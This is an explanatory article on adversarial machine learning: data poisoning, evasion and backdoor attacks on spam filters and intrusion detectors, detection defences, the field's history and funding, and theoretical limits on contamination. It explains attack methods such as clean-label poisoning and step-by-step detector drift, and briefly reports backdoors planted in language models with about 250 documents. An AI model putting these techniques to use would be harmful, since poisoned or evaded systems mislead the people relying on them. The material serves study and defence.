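# Detecting misleading and fraudulent data in machine learning: methods for adversarial settings and their academic and government origins

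## What misleading data is and what a detector is asked to do

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. An engineer collects data, runs an algorithm that fits a model to them, and uses the model to classify new cases, for example to decide whether an email is spam, whether a program is a virus, or which object a photograph shows. Some of the data come from people who gain when the model gets things wrong. Adversarial machine learning is the study of the attacks these people can make and the defences against them. Detecting misleading data is one branch of this field, and covers both bad examples in the training data and bad inputs to a model already in use.

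### A spam filter that retrains every week

An organisation might run one spam filter for all its staff. Spammers and honest correspondents both change their wording from month to month, so each week the organisation adds newly received mail to its training collection and retrains the filter. Anyone with an email account can interfere with the filter in two ways. A spammer can reword a message until the current filter lets it through. A more patient spammer can send mail solely to get it into the collection and make the next week's filter worse.

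Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail service to corrupt its spam classifier so that later malicious mail could get through, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy describes such attacks as difficult to mount in the real world, and the few cases it lists all involve systems that kept learning from new outside data.

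Training works on pairs. In each pair, x is the data (here, the words of a message) and y is the label, the answer that somebody has decided is right: 1 for spam, 0 for legitimate mail. A classifier is a function f that takes an x and returns a label. The training algorithm searches a family of candidate functions for the one that disagrees least with the labels. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write a common form of that search as follows:

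choose f to minimise Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The loss ℓ penalizes wrong answers, and the sum runs over every pair in the training set. The term ρ(f) measures how complicated f is, and λ sets how heavily that complexity counts against it. Without this term, the algorithm might produce something close to a lookup table, which would fit the training set perfectly but be useless on new mail.

The expression does not refer to next week's messages. Engineers apply the result to those messages anyway because they assume stationarity, meaning that future data come from the same distribution as the training data. In many uses this is roughly true, and small departures do little harm. An adversary violates the assumption on purpose, either by making future messages unlike past ones or by planting messages that make past data a poor guide to future data. Weekly retraining helps with changes that no adversary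 caused, but it also gives an adversary a new opportunity each week to influence the model. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) warned early on that an attack which shifts the model gradually may be hard to notice.

### Error, noise and deception

Data can mislead a model without anyone intending it. Sometimes the cause is an honest but systematic error. Barreno and colleagues recount a 2003 study by Mahoney and Chan of network traffic compiled for evaluating intrusion detectors. The traffic contained accidental artefacts, and a detector could learn to separate attacks from normal traffic by these alone. Sometimes the cause is noise, as when a tired employee clicks the wrong button. In deception, by contrast, somebody picks the bad examples for their effect on the model.

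The difference between random errors and deliberate manipulation matters even when the amount of bad data is the same. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the organisation's collection holds 10,000 messages and that the word "tender" occurs in 100 of them, all legitimate. If staff mislabel 2% of messages at random, about two of those 100 are marked as spam, and "tender" remains a good sign of honest mail. But suppose a competitor wants the organisation to miss its invitations to tender, and sends it 200 spam messages, equal to the same 2%, each containing the word. Now 200 of the 300 messages containing "tender" are spam, and a filter that relied on this word alone would block the next invitation.

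A method built for noise typically gives less weight to examples that disagree with their neighbours. This works on the carelessly labelled collection, where two odd messages stand out against 98. In the competitor's version, the honest messages are the minority, so the same method would give less weight to them and keep his. His 200 messages really are spam, so there is also no wrong label to correct.

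Real filters weigh many words at once, which makes the attack harder than this. Still, the survey by Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, supports a similar conclusion. They list several defences borrowed from work on noisy labels, including iterative trimmed loss minimisation, which repeatedly sets aside the examples with the highest loss and trains on the rest. They judge that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective when the planted examples carry correct labels or hide their purpose well, because such examples are statistically ordinary. They base this on two papers from 2021 and 2022, so it summarises experience with particular attacks and is not a proof.

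In 1993 Kearns and Li considered a learner that must, with high probability, reach an error rate of at most ε, while an attacker has full control over a fraction α of the training set, called the contamination rate. As Barreno and colleagues report the result, the attacker can in general prevent the learner from succeeding once α ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For a filter meant to err on no more than 1% of messages, that threshold is just under 1% of the training set. The theorem assumes the worst possible attacker and a formal model of learning that not every real system fits, but it shows that a learner with a demanding accuracy target can tolerate very little contamination.

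### Three axes from 2006 and the current vocabulary

A 2006 paper by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. Several of the same researchers refined these axes in 2010.

One axis is influence. A causative attack alters what the model learns from, whereas an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the model already makes. The 2010 paper gives an example of a causative attack. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records which words occur but not their order cannot tell the two messages apart, so after training on the harmless one as legitimate mail, it is more likely to let the spam through. The attack fails if the spam campaign starts before the filter is retrained, and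 it is harder with a word like "Viagra" that already counts heavily against a message. An exploratory attacker would instead replace the words that give the spam away with rarer synonyms, though the altered message may sell fewer watches.

Another axis is the type of security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful material accepted, which for a spam filter means false negatives. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues used "availability attack" for one that causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable, but by 2010 they used the term for denial of service, usually through false positives. The competitor with his 200 messages is mounting an availability attack in the later sense, and the Berkeley group tried attacks of this type on SpamBayes, a real spam filter.

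The remaining axis is specificity, which ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. An attack that gets one particular invitation blocked is targeted. At the indiscriminate end, an attacker fills spam with everyday words so that the filter starts rejecting ordinary mail of every sort.

Two choices on each of the three axes make eight classes, and known attacks are spread unevenly among them. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system. They suspected that there are easier ways to cause a denial of service without touching the training data. For instance, a spammer can forge the victim's address as the sender of a large campaign, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail.

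NIST's 2025 edition classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The older classes correspond roughly to NIST's as follows.

| Class in the Berkeley taxonomy | Spam example | Nearest NIST term |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Harmless mail prepares the filter to pass a coming campaign | Targeted poisoning, or backdoor poisoning if a trigger is involved |
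| Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Spam full of everyday words makes the filter block ordinary mail | Availability poisoning |
| Causative, availability, targeted | Spam full of one sender's vocabulary makes the filter block that sender's message | Targeted poisoning |
| Exploratory, integrity | A spammer rewords a message until it passes | Evasion |
| Exploratory, availability | Emails with images that take long to analyse hold up delivery | Energy-latency attack |

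NIST's categories mostly match the Berkeley axes, but NIST classifies all targeted poisoning as an integrity violation, while a targeted attack on the Berkeley axes can violate either integrity or availability. NIST also has a separate goal, privacy compromise, for attackers who want to extract information about a model or its training data.

Poisoning now means interference at the training stage. A poisoned example is a training example inserted or altered to change what the model learns. NIST also counts direct tampering with a model's parameters as poisoning, and such tampering need not leave any trace in the data. An evasion input, which NIST calls an adversarial example, is one altered to make a trained model misjudge it. Evasion inputs are often crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages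 had marked as uncertain. They found 100 evasion inputs, made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. The review would have missed pages that the detector confidently judged to be legitimate.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a spammer might slip innocent messages containing an odd phrase into a spam filter's training set, labelled as legitimate, and later add the phrase to whatever he wants delivered. The filter works as before on mail without the phrase. The attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and the input. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires both.

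Clean-label poisoning is poisoning in which every example carries a label that a human checker would accept. It suits attackers who can submit data but can't control how the defender labels it. Malware detection is a typical setting, because anyone can upload a file to a threat-sharing service, which then labels it with antivirus signatures or some other outside method. The watch messages and the "tender" messages are both examples of clean-label poisoning, since the watch messages are harmless and carry the label "legitimate", while the "tender" messages are spam and carry the label "spam".

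### Inputs, outputs and two kinds of error

A detector is a procedure for telling tampered data from honest data. Some detectors run before training and return a score for each training example or a list of suspect examples. Others examine a trained model for signs of a backdoor, or check inputs one at a time while the model is in use. Some work on the raw data and others on the representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes internally for an input. A detector may also need a trusted set, a small body of data that the defender has verified as honest. The organisation's trusted set could be a few hundred messages that an employee has read and labelled by hand.

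The detector can flag honest data or miss tampered data. Its false positives are honest training examples marked as poisoned, which are different from the spam filter's false positives, legitimate messages marked as spam. The competitor's mail is both spam and poison, so a filter is right to mark it as spam and a detector is wrong to pass it as honest. The detector's false-positive rate is the share of honest data that it wrongly flags. Most detectors have a threshold, and lowering it catches more poison but also flags more honest mail. Some kinds of honest mail can be flagged more often than others. The first messages from a new supplier, or mail in a language few of the staff use, are unusual for innocent reasons, and a filter that never trains on them will probably judge them badly.

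The most direct way to act on a suspicion is sanitization, which means removing suspect examples before the final training run. Its success depends entirely on picking the right ones.

A defender can instead keep all the data and limit how much any of it influences the model. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues proposed doing this with the complexity penalty in the training formula. Increasing λ, the penalty's weight, favors simpler functions that fit individual examples less closely, which reduces the influence of planted examples. It also reduces the influence of honest ones, so a mail filter adapts more slowly to real changes in the mail. Statisticians have a more exact tool, the robust estimator, whose result changes only by a bounded amount when a fraction α of the data is arbitrary.

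The least a detector can be asked to do is raise an alarm when a model has been compromised. The 2006 paper suggested keeping a special test set of known intrusions and close variants of them, and treating an unusually high number of misses after training as a sign of compromise. Vassilev and colleagues point out that availability poisoning can usually be detected from standard accuracy figures because the damage is large. A backdoor or targeted attack changes the model's output on only a few inputs, so the figures stay normal unless the test set happens to contain one of them. An alarm also leaves the operator with a bad model and doesn't identify the data responsible. That data is easier to trace with provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and whether it has changed since.

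The attacker may know which option the defender takes. Barreno and colleagues model the contest as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker then chooses how to produce the data. They assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, on the usual security principle that it is better to overestimate an opponent. An adaptive attacker also knows the detector and designs his data to pass it. For example, if the organisation starts discarding messages that contain an unusually large number of different words, the vandal with the everyday vocabulary can spread the same words over more, shorter emails.

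## The first research programme and the agencies that paid for it

Spammers were adapting to filters years before the field had a name. They misspelled the words that filters looked for and added words from ordinary mail. In 2005 they began putting their text in images, which filters that counted words could not read. Biggio and Roli recount in *Wild Patterns* (2018), their history of the field, that defenders responded by collecting fingerprints of known spam images and using software to extract text from images. Spammers then covered their images with random noise, much like the noise in the CAPTCHA puzzles that keep bots off websites, and defenders began training classifiers on how the images looked.

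Attackers and defenders were each reacting to the other's last move. The researchers who founded adversarial machine learning wanted to anticipate the attacker's next move. They began with spam filters and intrusion detectors that used machine learning, which attackers were already targeting.

### Spam, intrusions and worms, 2002 to 2006

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington modelled spam filtering as a game in which both the filter and the spammer incur penalties for their moves. In 2005 Daniel Lowd, also at Washington, and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research studied how a spammer could find a filter's weak spots by sending it test messages. Barreno and colleagues mention a similar idea from a practitioner, John Graham-Cumming, who spoke at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. He described how an attacker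 could train a second filter on the outputs of the one under attack, then use it to find words that would get spam past the original.

The starting date of 2004 is debatable. Many papers choose 2014, because that year Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could fool a deep neural network. Biggio and Roli, who defended the earlier date, belong to the older line of work and have a stake in its priority, but the publication dates support them. If anything, 2004 is too late. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2011 overview by Huang, Joseph and colleagues in the Berkeley group (the NIST taxonomy later took the same title), cites two 2002 papers on evading intrusion detectors, including David Wagner and Paolo Soto's paper on "mimicry attacks". Kearns and Li had published their theorem on malicious errors in 1993.

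An intrusion detector monitors a computer or a network for signs of a break-in. Experts traditionally wrote its rules by hand, but the rules often missed new kinds of intrusion. Several groups therefore proposed detectors that learn normal activity and report departures from it. Salvatore Stolfo's group at Columbia University applied the idea to email in 2003 and 2004, detecting a spreading virus by comparing email activity with profiles of how people normally send mail. The same group later developed a method for sanitizing an intrusion detector's training data.

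In 2006 two groups published attacks on systems that learn to recognise worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without help. Such a system collects suspicious traffic and turns what the samples have in common into a signature, a pattern for the network to block. James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song attacked a system called Polygraph. In their "red herring" attack, the worm's author adds irrelevant features to every early copy. Polygraph includes these features in the signature, so later copies that leave them out no longer match.

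Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok instead got a system called Autograph to block legitimate traffic. Autograph first picks out machines that seem infected, then derives blocking rules from what those machines send. The attacker's machine scans the network so that Autograph marks it as infected. The machine then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests to a service, and Autograph writes a rule that blocks real users of that service.

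Newsome and colleagues described a similar attack that made Polygraph block harmless traffic, and they speculated briefly that it might work on spam filters. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues point out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that Newsome's group never evaluated that attack against a real system. The Berkeley group turned to SpamBayes partly to fill this gap.

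### How the Berkeley group came to the problem

Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), traces the Berkeley researchers' work on poisoned data to two earlier projects. In one, at Duke University, he trained neural networks to recognise landmines from metal-detector readings and judged them by their success on known mines. He overlooked the possibility that mine makers might redesign their products to defeat the detector.

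At Berkeley he worked with Anthony Joseph, Steve Martin, Anil Sewani and Karl Chen on a detector for email viruses. Antivirus companies were still producing signatures by hand, which left machines unprotected for hours or days while a new virus spread. The Berkeley detector instead examined outgoing mail, on the reasoning that an infected computer behaves very differently from its owner. It described each message by seven numbers, including how many files were attached, how often the machine had recently sent mail, and how much the length of recent messages varied.

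A program trained only on normal mail picked out unusual messages. A classifier fitted to the individual user then sorted these into viral and non-viral. If too many of a machine's last ten messages looked viral, the system could cut the machine off until an administrator had disinfected it. In tests on six viruses, the first program alone wrongly flagged between 16.5% and 18.5% of normal mail. Adding the classifier reduced this to 1% or less but meant missing 2% to 4% of the viral messages.

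Nelson later criticised this design because the system called a message viral only if it looked suspicious at both stages, so a virus needed to get past only one of them. No one on the team had considered that the training data might contain malicious mail. That omission led to Nelson's first project on adversarial learning, a master's thesis of December 2005 on how many planted points an attacker needs to skew a simple outlier detector.

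Joseph and J. D. Tygar, a computer security specialist, supervised the work that followed. Their students included Marco Barreno, Nelson and Benjamin Rubinstein. The group adopted practices from computer security, such as studying attacks before anyone mounts them. It also followed the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, and so assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Nelson cautioned that an analysis that gives the attacker unlimited power may be needlessly pessimistic and reveals little about how a system would perform against a realistic opponent.

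### What the 2006 paper proposed for detection

Barreno, Nelson, Sears, Joseph and Tygar presented *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* at a computer security conference in Taipei in March 2006. People remember the paper mostly for its taxonomy of attacks, but it also suggests several ways to detect an attack in progress.

The special test set was meant to detect poisoning and would contain known intrusions and some random points that resemble intrusions. This method takes little effort and needs no access to the planted data, but the defender must already know roughly which intrusion the attacker wants to get through.

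Barreno and colleagues suggested a way to detect an attacker who is probing a finished model. Such an attacker will try many similar inputs near the decision boundary, where the model's verdict changes from "normal" to "intrusion". The defender can run a separate clustering algorithm, which groups similar items, over everything the model has classified. If a large group suddenly appears near the boundary, one person may be probing systematically. The researchers proposed this defence only against naive attackers. They compared it to detecting port scans, in which an intruder tries one network entry point after another, and noted that port-scan detection had already become an arms race. A patient attacker could presumably avoid creating a sudden cluster by spreading his probes over weeks or mixing them with ordinary traffic.

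They also described a trap in which the defender tricks the attacker into believing that a particular intrusion was missing from the training data and would therefore go undetected. If that intrusion then becomes more frequent, the defender knows that somebody is trying to exploit the supposed gap. To test how firmly the training data support a single verdict, they suggested making small changes to the training set and measuring the effect. Large effects would mean that the set is easy to manipulate, though they would not show that anyone had manipulated it.

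The paper treats drift, a gradual movement of the model or its data, only as an open question. It predicts that attacks will have side effects such as drift or odd patterns in the data, especially in systems that retrain continually, but does not establish when these would reveal the attacker.

The paper offers no experiments to support these ideas, calls its defences speculative, and leaves their effectiveness to future research. Its one worked-out result is a calculation of the effort an attacker needs against a detector that draws a sphere around normal data.

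Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which Nelson and colleagues built in 2008 for the SpamBayes filter, came closest to a working version of these ideas. Like the test set of 2006, it measures the effect of training on held-out data. But RONI trains with and without one message at a time, so it can also identify which message to throw out. The 2008 paper does not present RONI as a development of the earlier proposals, and they may be similar only because the same people were thinking about the same problem.

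Nelson reports that he and his colleagues tested drift by poisoning a detector of unusual network traffic with junk traffic that grew a little every week. When the junk grew by 15% a week, the detector rejected a significant amount in the early weeks, but after that it had absorbed too much to recognise more. When the junk grew by 5% a week or less, the detector never rejected a significant amount. The slower attacks took longer to do their damage, but a patient attacker could wait. The group's remedy, ANTIDOTE, replaced the original statistical method with a robust estimator.

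### Groups and meetings up to 2013

By 2008 the Berkeley group could disable a spam filter and had developed a first defence. Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), also returned to the problem of email viruses. His detector combined patterns common to all users with each user's habits, and he reports that it caught many viruses designed to evade detection. ANTIDOTE followed in 2009.

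Meetings brought separate research groups together into a field. In 2007 researchers held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop led to a 2010 special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, edited by Pavel Laskov and Richard Lippmann. The issue included *The security of machine learning*, the Berkeley group's longer account of its taxonomy.

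AISec, a yearly workshop on artificial intelligence and security, meets alongside one of the main computer security conferences. The 2011 meeting was the fourth and the 2017 meeting the tenth, which puts the first in 2008. However, *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025), a lecture that reuses the title of the 2018 history, lists the first edition next to the years 2004 to 2006. Tygar gave an invited talk on the Berkeley project at AISec in 2010, and the 2011 overview grew out of it. In 2012 the German seminar centre at Schloss Dagstuhl hosted a workshop on machine learning methods for computer security, which Biggio and Roli list under 2013.

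By 2011 the Berkeley researchers were dispersing. The title page of Huang and colleagues' paper lists Nelson at the University of Tübingen in Germany, Rubinstein at Microsoft Research, and Ling Huang at an Intel laboratory. Laskov, also in Tübingen, had worked with Marius Kloft to give Nelson's early sphere model more realistic rules for retraining. At the University of Cagliari in Italy, Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli were studying how combinations of classifiers behave under attack. The two European groups soon worked together, and in 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published a poisoning attack on support vector machines, then among the most popular classifiers. Ten years later the paper won the Test of Time award from the conference where it had appeared.

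The groups also corrected each other, as they did in 2013 over malicious PDF files. Nedim Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector for these files and tried to evade it. In the result Biggio quotes, their most aggressive strategy got half the malicious files past a linear classifier, which adds up weighted evidence, but only 0.025% past a nonlinear one. They said they had no rigorous explanation, but supposed that the nonlinear transformation hid the relevant features from an attacker.

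Later that year Biggio and colleagues treated evasion as an optimisation problem. Their attacker calculates which small change to the file lowers the classifier's score fastest, makes it, and repeats. The method also worked against nonlinear classifiers, and it worked even when the attacker could not see the real classifier and practised on a substitute trained on 100 files instead of 500. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov themselves used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. The detector had seemed strong in the first test because the attacks were weak.

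### What the acknowledgements reveal about the money

The best evidence of who paid for the early work is in the acknowledgements of the Berkeley researchers' papers and theses. In 2006 the researchers thanked the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most basic computer science research at American universities, and the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. They gave no award numbers that year, but their acknowledgements were more detailed from 2008 on.

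| Work | US federal support | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | NSF; HSARPA | None named |
| Nelson and colleagues, 2008, and Barreno, 2008 | NSF and Air Force through the TRUST centre; HSARPA and Air Force through DETERlab | Companies through TRUST; California's MICRO grants; Siemens |
| Nelson, 2010 | As in 2008 | Companies through TRUST and the RAD Lab; MICRO grants through the RAD Lab |
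| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | NSF through TRUST; HSARPA through DETERlab; State Department through a Berkeley project against censorship | Alexander von Humboldt Foundation; technology companies |

TRUST, the Team for Research in Ubiquitous Secure Technology, was a research centre supported by the NSF under award CCF-0424422. Its other contributors included the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and many firms, among them Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Symantec. DETERlab was a laboratory for experiments in cyberattack defence. The Air Force appears twice among the funders, each time through an intermediary. MICRO was a California state programme for research in microelectronics and computing.

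The acknowledgements don't state the amounts or purposes of the awards, but the award numbers give some indication of their dates. An NSF number begins with the fiscal year in which the proposal arrived, so the TRUST proposal dates from fiscal 2004, before Nelson's master's thesis and the Taipei paper. NSF therefore cannot have created the centre in response to the group's findings, and the centre's name suggests a much wider subject, computer security in general. The two Air Force numbers indicate grants from fiscal 2006 and 2007. The Berkeley researchers had begun to publish by then, so the dates alone don't show whether the Air Force had their work in mind.

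An acknowledgement proves that support existed, but not how much of a broad security grant went to this particular work or whether the sponsor asked for it. The standard disclaimer, that the opinions are the authors' own and need not reflect those of any funding agency, does not answer either question. The state grants show how loosely such lists can be drawn up. The 2008 acknowledgement lists the two MICRO grants separately, alongside Siemens. Nelson's thesis lists the same two grant numbers under the RAD Lab, a Berkeley laboratory for large computer systems, and omits Siemens.

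DETERlab's part is equally unclear. The experiments in the 2008 spam paper trained SpamBayes on an archive of old email, which does not require a special laboratory for studying cyberattacks. The grant may have paid salaries, or the authors may have used the laboratory's computers.

Both doctoral theses are also in the Defense Department's archive of technical reports. The boxes for the contract number, grant number and sponsoring agency are empty on both theses' standard cover forms. That fits a broad grant better than a commissioned study, although whoever filled in the forms may have skipped the boxes.

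Public money also paid for data that the field used. The flawed network traffic that Mahoney and Chan analysed in 2003 came from a 1999 evaluation of intrusion detectors by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The Berkeley spam experiments used 92,189 emails from the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of evaluations that NIST runs.

The paper trail shows that civilian, homeland-security and military research money helped to sustain the Berkeley group for at least five years, alongside money from industry. It doesn't show that any agency asked for a detector of poisoned data. It also covers only one university, so it doesn't show who paid for the work in Washington, at Columbia or in Cagliari.

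### Funding under the subject's own name

Interest grew rapidly after the 2014 results on deep neural networks. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 new papers on adversarial examples and defences against them in the two years before their 2018 history. In October 2018 the National Science Foundation announced a five-year, $10 million grant for a new Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, devoted to the security of machine learning itself (*NSF Announces $78.2 Million to Support Frontiers of Cybersecurity, Privacy Research*, 2018). It was the headline award in a $78.2 million portfolio of more than 225 cybersecurity projects. Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University led the centre, whose other members were Stanford, Virginia, Wisconsin-Madison and the University of California campuses at Berkeley and San Diego.

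Unlike with TRUST, the sponsor stated its purpose. The centre would investigate how to defend trained models against adversarial inputs, look for rigorous measures of how robust models and training data are, and study the abuse of models that generate content. Poisoning falls under the second aim. NSF's announcement lists the manipulation of models during training as one of several weaknesses, after easily deceived image recognition systems and malware detectors that attackers can evade.

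*$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Patringenaru, 2018), the San Diego campus's announcement, is more ambitious on this point and promises new training methods that are "immune to manipulation". Both documents are press releases from the start of the project and describe plans. Neither lists detecting bad training examples as a separate goal. A training method that withstands manipulation might make such detection less necessary, since the defender could leave the bad examples in.

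American intelligence agencies use software to draw conclusions from many sources at once, and they worried that some of those sources might be hostile. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for a National Academies workshop on the problem. *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019) describes the proceedings. The planning committee had the task of "ensuring the quality of machine-generated analytic products from multi-source data". Its members came from universities, from companies such as IBM and Microsoft, and from the defence contractor Alion.

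One part of the workshop dealt with detecting and mitigating attacks, and included talks on using AI for security and securing AI, and on circumventing defences against adversarial examples. Under the Academies' rules, proceedings record what individual speakers said, and neither the other participants nor the planning committee endorse it. The volume therefore shows which topics interested the intelligence agencies, but contains no official recommendation of any detector. Around the same time, their research agency, IARPA, began funding backdoor detection directly through its TrojAI programme, and DARPA started GARD, a programme on defending models against deception.

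## Deciding how much bad data to plan for

Before running a screen on training data, the defender usually has to decide how much bad data to plan for. Suppose the organisation with the spam filter sets its screen to discard the most suspicious 1% of its 10,000 messages, and the competitor has planted 200. Even a perfect ranking leaves 100 planted messages in the collection. If the organisation discards 5% instead, a perfect ranking removes all 200 but also removes 300 honest messages. Robust estimators require the same decision, because their guarantees hold only up to a stated fraction α of bad data.

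The amount of bad data to plan for is the share of the training data an attacker could control. The defender can rarely measure this from the data alone, because counting the poisoned examples would mean finding them first. The defender has to estimate it from who can add data, how much each person can add, and who decides the labels. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues treated this share as part of the threat model, a profile of the attacker's motives and capabilities that comes before any test of a defence. They also considered how freely the attacker can choose the contents of the data.

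### Fractions, counts and limits on content

Theorists usually state the budget as the contamination rate α. A fraction suits an attacker whose output grows with the collection, such as a spammer who sends 2% of all the mail the organisation receives. The rate doesn't specify how the honest examples he replaces are chosen. Kearns and Li's basic model in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* gives each example a probability α of coming from the attacker, so the replaced examples are chosen at random. They also mention a stronger attacker who picks which fraction α of the sample to alter, and who could, for instance, overwrite every honest message from one supplier.

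A count is a good measure of bad data when each item takes the attacker money or effort, such as opening an account. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts the insertions and deletions that turn the honest training set into the poisoned one. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

The choice matters when the collection grows, because 200 planted messages are 2% of 10,000 but only 0.02% of a million. Whether the larger collection is safer depends on the learning algorithm. In 2025, researchers found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes, even though the larger models were trained on far more text.

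The budget can also restrict what the attacker does to each example. If staff label all mail by hand, an outsider can choose the words of a message but not its label, while a bribed member of staff might be able to change only labels. Some guarantees hold even if the attacker alters every image in the training set, as long as the total change is small. Levine and Feizi note that one such method, by Weber and colleagues, could guarantee protection against at most two pixels' worth of change in total across 13,007 images of handwritten digits.

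### Two situations that look the same

Kearns and Li proved their limit, α < ε/(1 + ε), by describing two situations that an attacker can make indistinguishable. Suppose a filter must misclassify less than 10% of spam and less than 10% of legitimate mail, so ε = 0.10. Most spam advertises watches, and most legitimate mail comes from colleagues. There are also two rarer kinds of message, one about tenders and one about grants. One kind is spam and makes up 10% of all spam, and the other is legitimate and makes up 10% of legitimate mail, but the designer doesn't know which is which.

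The designer collects 1,000 examples of spam, and the attacker controls about 91 of them. If tender mail is spam, the 909 honest examples include about 91 tender messages, and the attacker adds 91 grant messages falsely labeled as spam. If grant mail is spam, he adds tender messages instead.

| Examples labelled "spam" | If tender mail is spam | If grant mail is spam |
|---|---|---|
| Watch adverts | 818 honest | 818 honest |
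| Tender messages | 91 honest | 91 false |
| Grant messages | 91 false | 91 honest |

The designer sees the same 1,000 messages in both cases. The attacker does the equivalent with the examples of legitimate mail, so they don't help either. If tender mail is spam, the filter must block it and pass grant mail, because letting tender mail through would miss 10% of spam and blocking grant mail would lose 10% of legitimate mail, both of which are too much. If grant mail is spam, the filter must do the opposite. No filter can do both, so the designer can only guess.

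The general formula follows from the same comparison. Honest examples make up 1 − α of the sample, and the rare kind of spam makes up ε of those, or (1 − α)ε of the whole. The attacker's false examples make up α. The two situations look identical when

α = (1 − α)ε, which gives α = ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.10 this is 1/11, or about 9.1%. An attacker with a larger share can make the surplus examples honest, so the argument covers every α at or above that value.

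A larger sample doesn't help the designer, because it only contains more of the same mixture. Below the limit, more data can help, but the amount needed grows quickly as α approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner whose contamination rate is Δ below the limit needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how rich the family of candidate functions is. Halving Δ quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

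The proof relies on three conditions, and a real system may not meet all of them. The candidate functions must include one that fits each situation, as nearly any useful family does. The honest data must contain rare kinds of message in the proportions the attack needs. The proof can assume this because Kearns and Li require a learner to work on every possible distribution. The attacker must also be able to attach false labels. If staff read and correctly labelled every message, this construction would fail, though clean-label attacks would remain possible.

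The limit is an upper bound, and a given filter may not get close to it. Kearns and Li also show that a learner can succeed when α is below ε/4 (2.5% in the filter's case), provided it has enough data and finds a function that disagrees with nearly as few examples as possible. Finding such a function may take an impractical amount of computation.

Learners that see only one kind of example, such as intrusion detectors trained only on normal activity, can tolerate much less bad data. For rules of the form "normal if these conditions all hold", with conditions chosen from n yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li show that a learner with only normal examples needs α below ε/(n − 1) to succeed. With 11 features and ε = 0.10, the limit is 1%.

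The theory confirms that random mistakes are far less damaging than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) classes random mistakes as "benign" noise. Kearns and Li cite earlier work by Angluin and Laird showing that, for some families of rules, efficient algorithms can cope with any fixed rate of random mislabelling below 50%. A filter using such an algorithm could in principle survive 40% random mislabelling and still fail with 9.1% deliberate contamination.

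The federal government funded work on this theory well before the Berkeley project. Kearns and Li worked on it at Harvard in the 1980s with grants from the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation.

### Moving a detector step by step

An attacker can build on the effect of one round of retraining in the next. Barreno and colleagues (2006) calculated how many data points an attacker needs to do this against a simple detector.

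The detector represents each event, such as a network connection, as a point in space. It draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points, treats everything inside as normal, and reports everything outside. It retrains only on points it has accepted, which screens out any planted point that falls outside the sphere.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular intrusion that lies outside the sphere. He draws a straight line from the centre to the intrusion and plants a point where the line crosses the sphere's surface, since that is the most useful point the detector will still accept. Retraining moves the average, and the sphere with it, towards the intrusion. The line now crosses the surface closer to the intrusion, and he plants his next point there.

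Suppose first that the detector has no honest data to hold its centre in place. After one round the attacker's first point is the whole training set, so the centre moves a full radius. His second point lies one radius further on but supplies only half of the average, so the centre moves half a radius. The third point moves it a third of a radius. After M points, planted one per round, the centre has moved

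1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M radii.

It takes four points to move the centre more than two radii, 11 points to move it more than three, 31 points for more than four, and 83 points for more than five. After 83 points, the sphere covers an intrusion that was six radii from the original centre. Each additional radius multiplies the number of points needed by roughly 2.7, because each new point moves the centre less as points accumulate.

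Barreno and colleagues also give a general lower bound of e^(D−1) points for moving the centre by D radii, which is 55 points when D = 5. This is lower than 83 because the bound is calculated as if an attacker could add fractions of a point.

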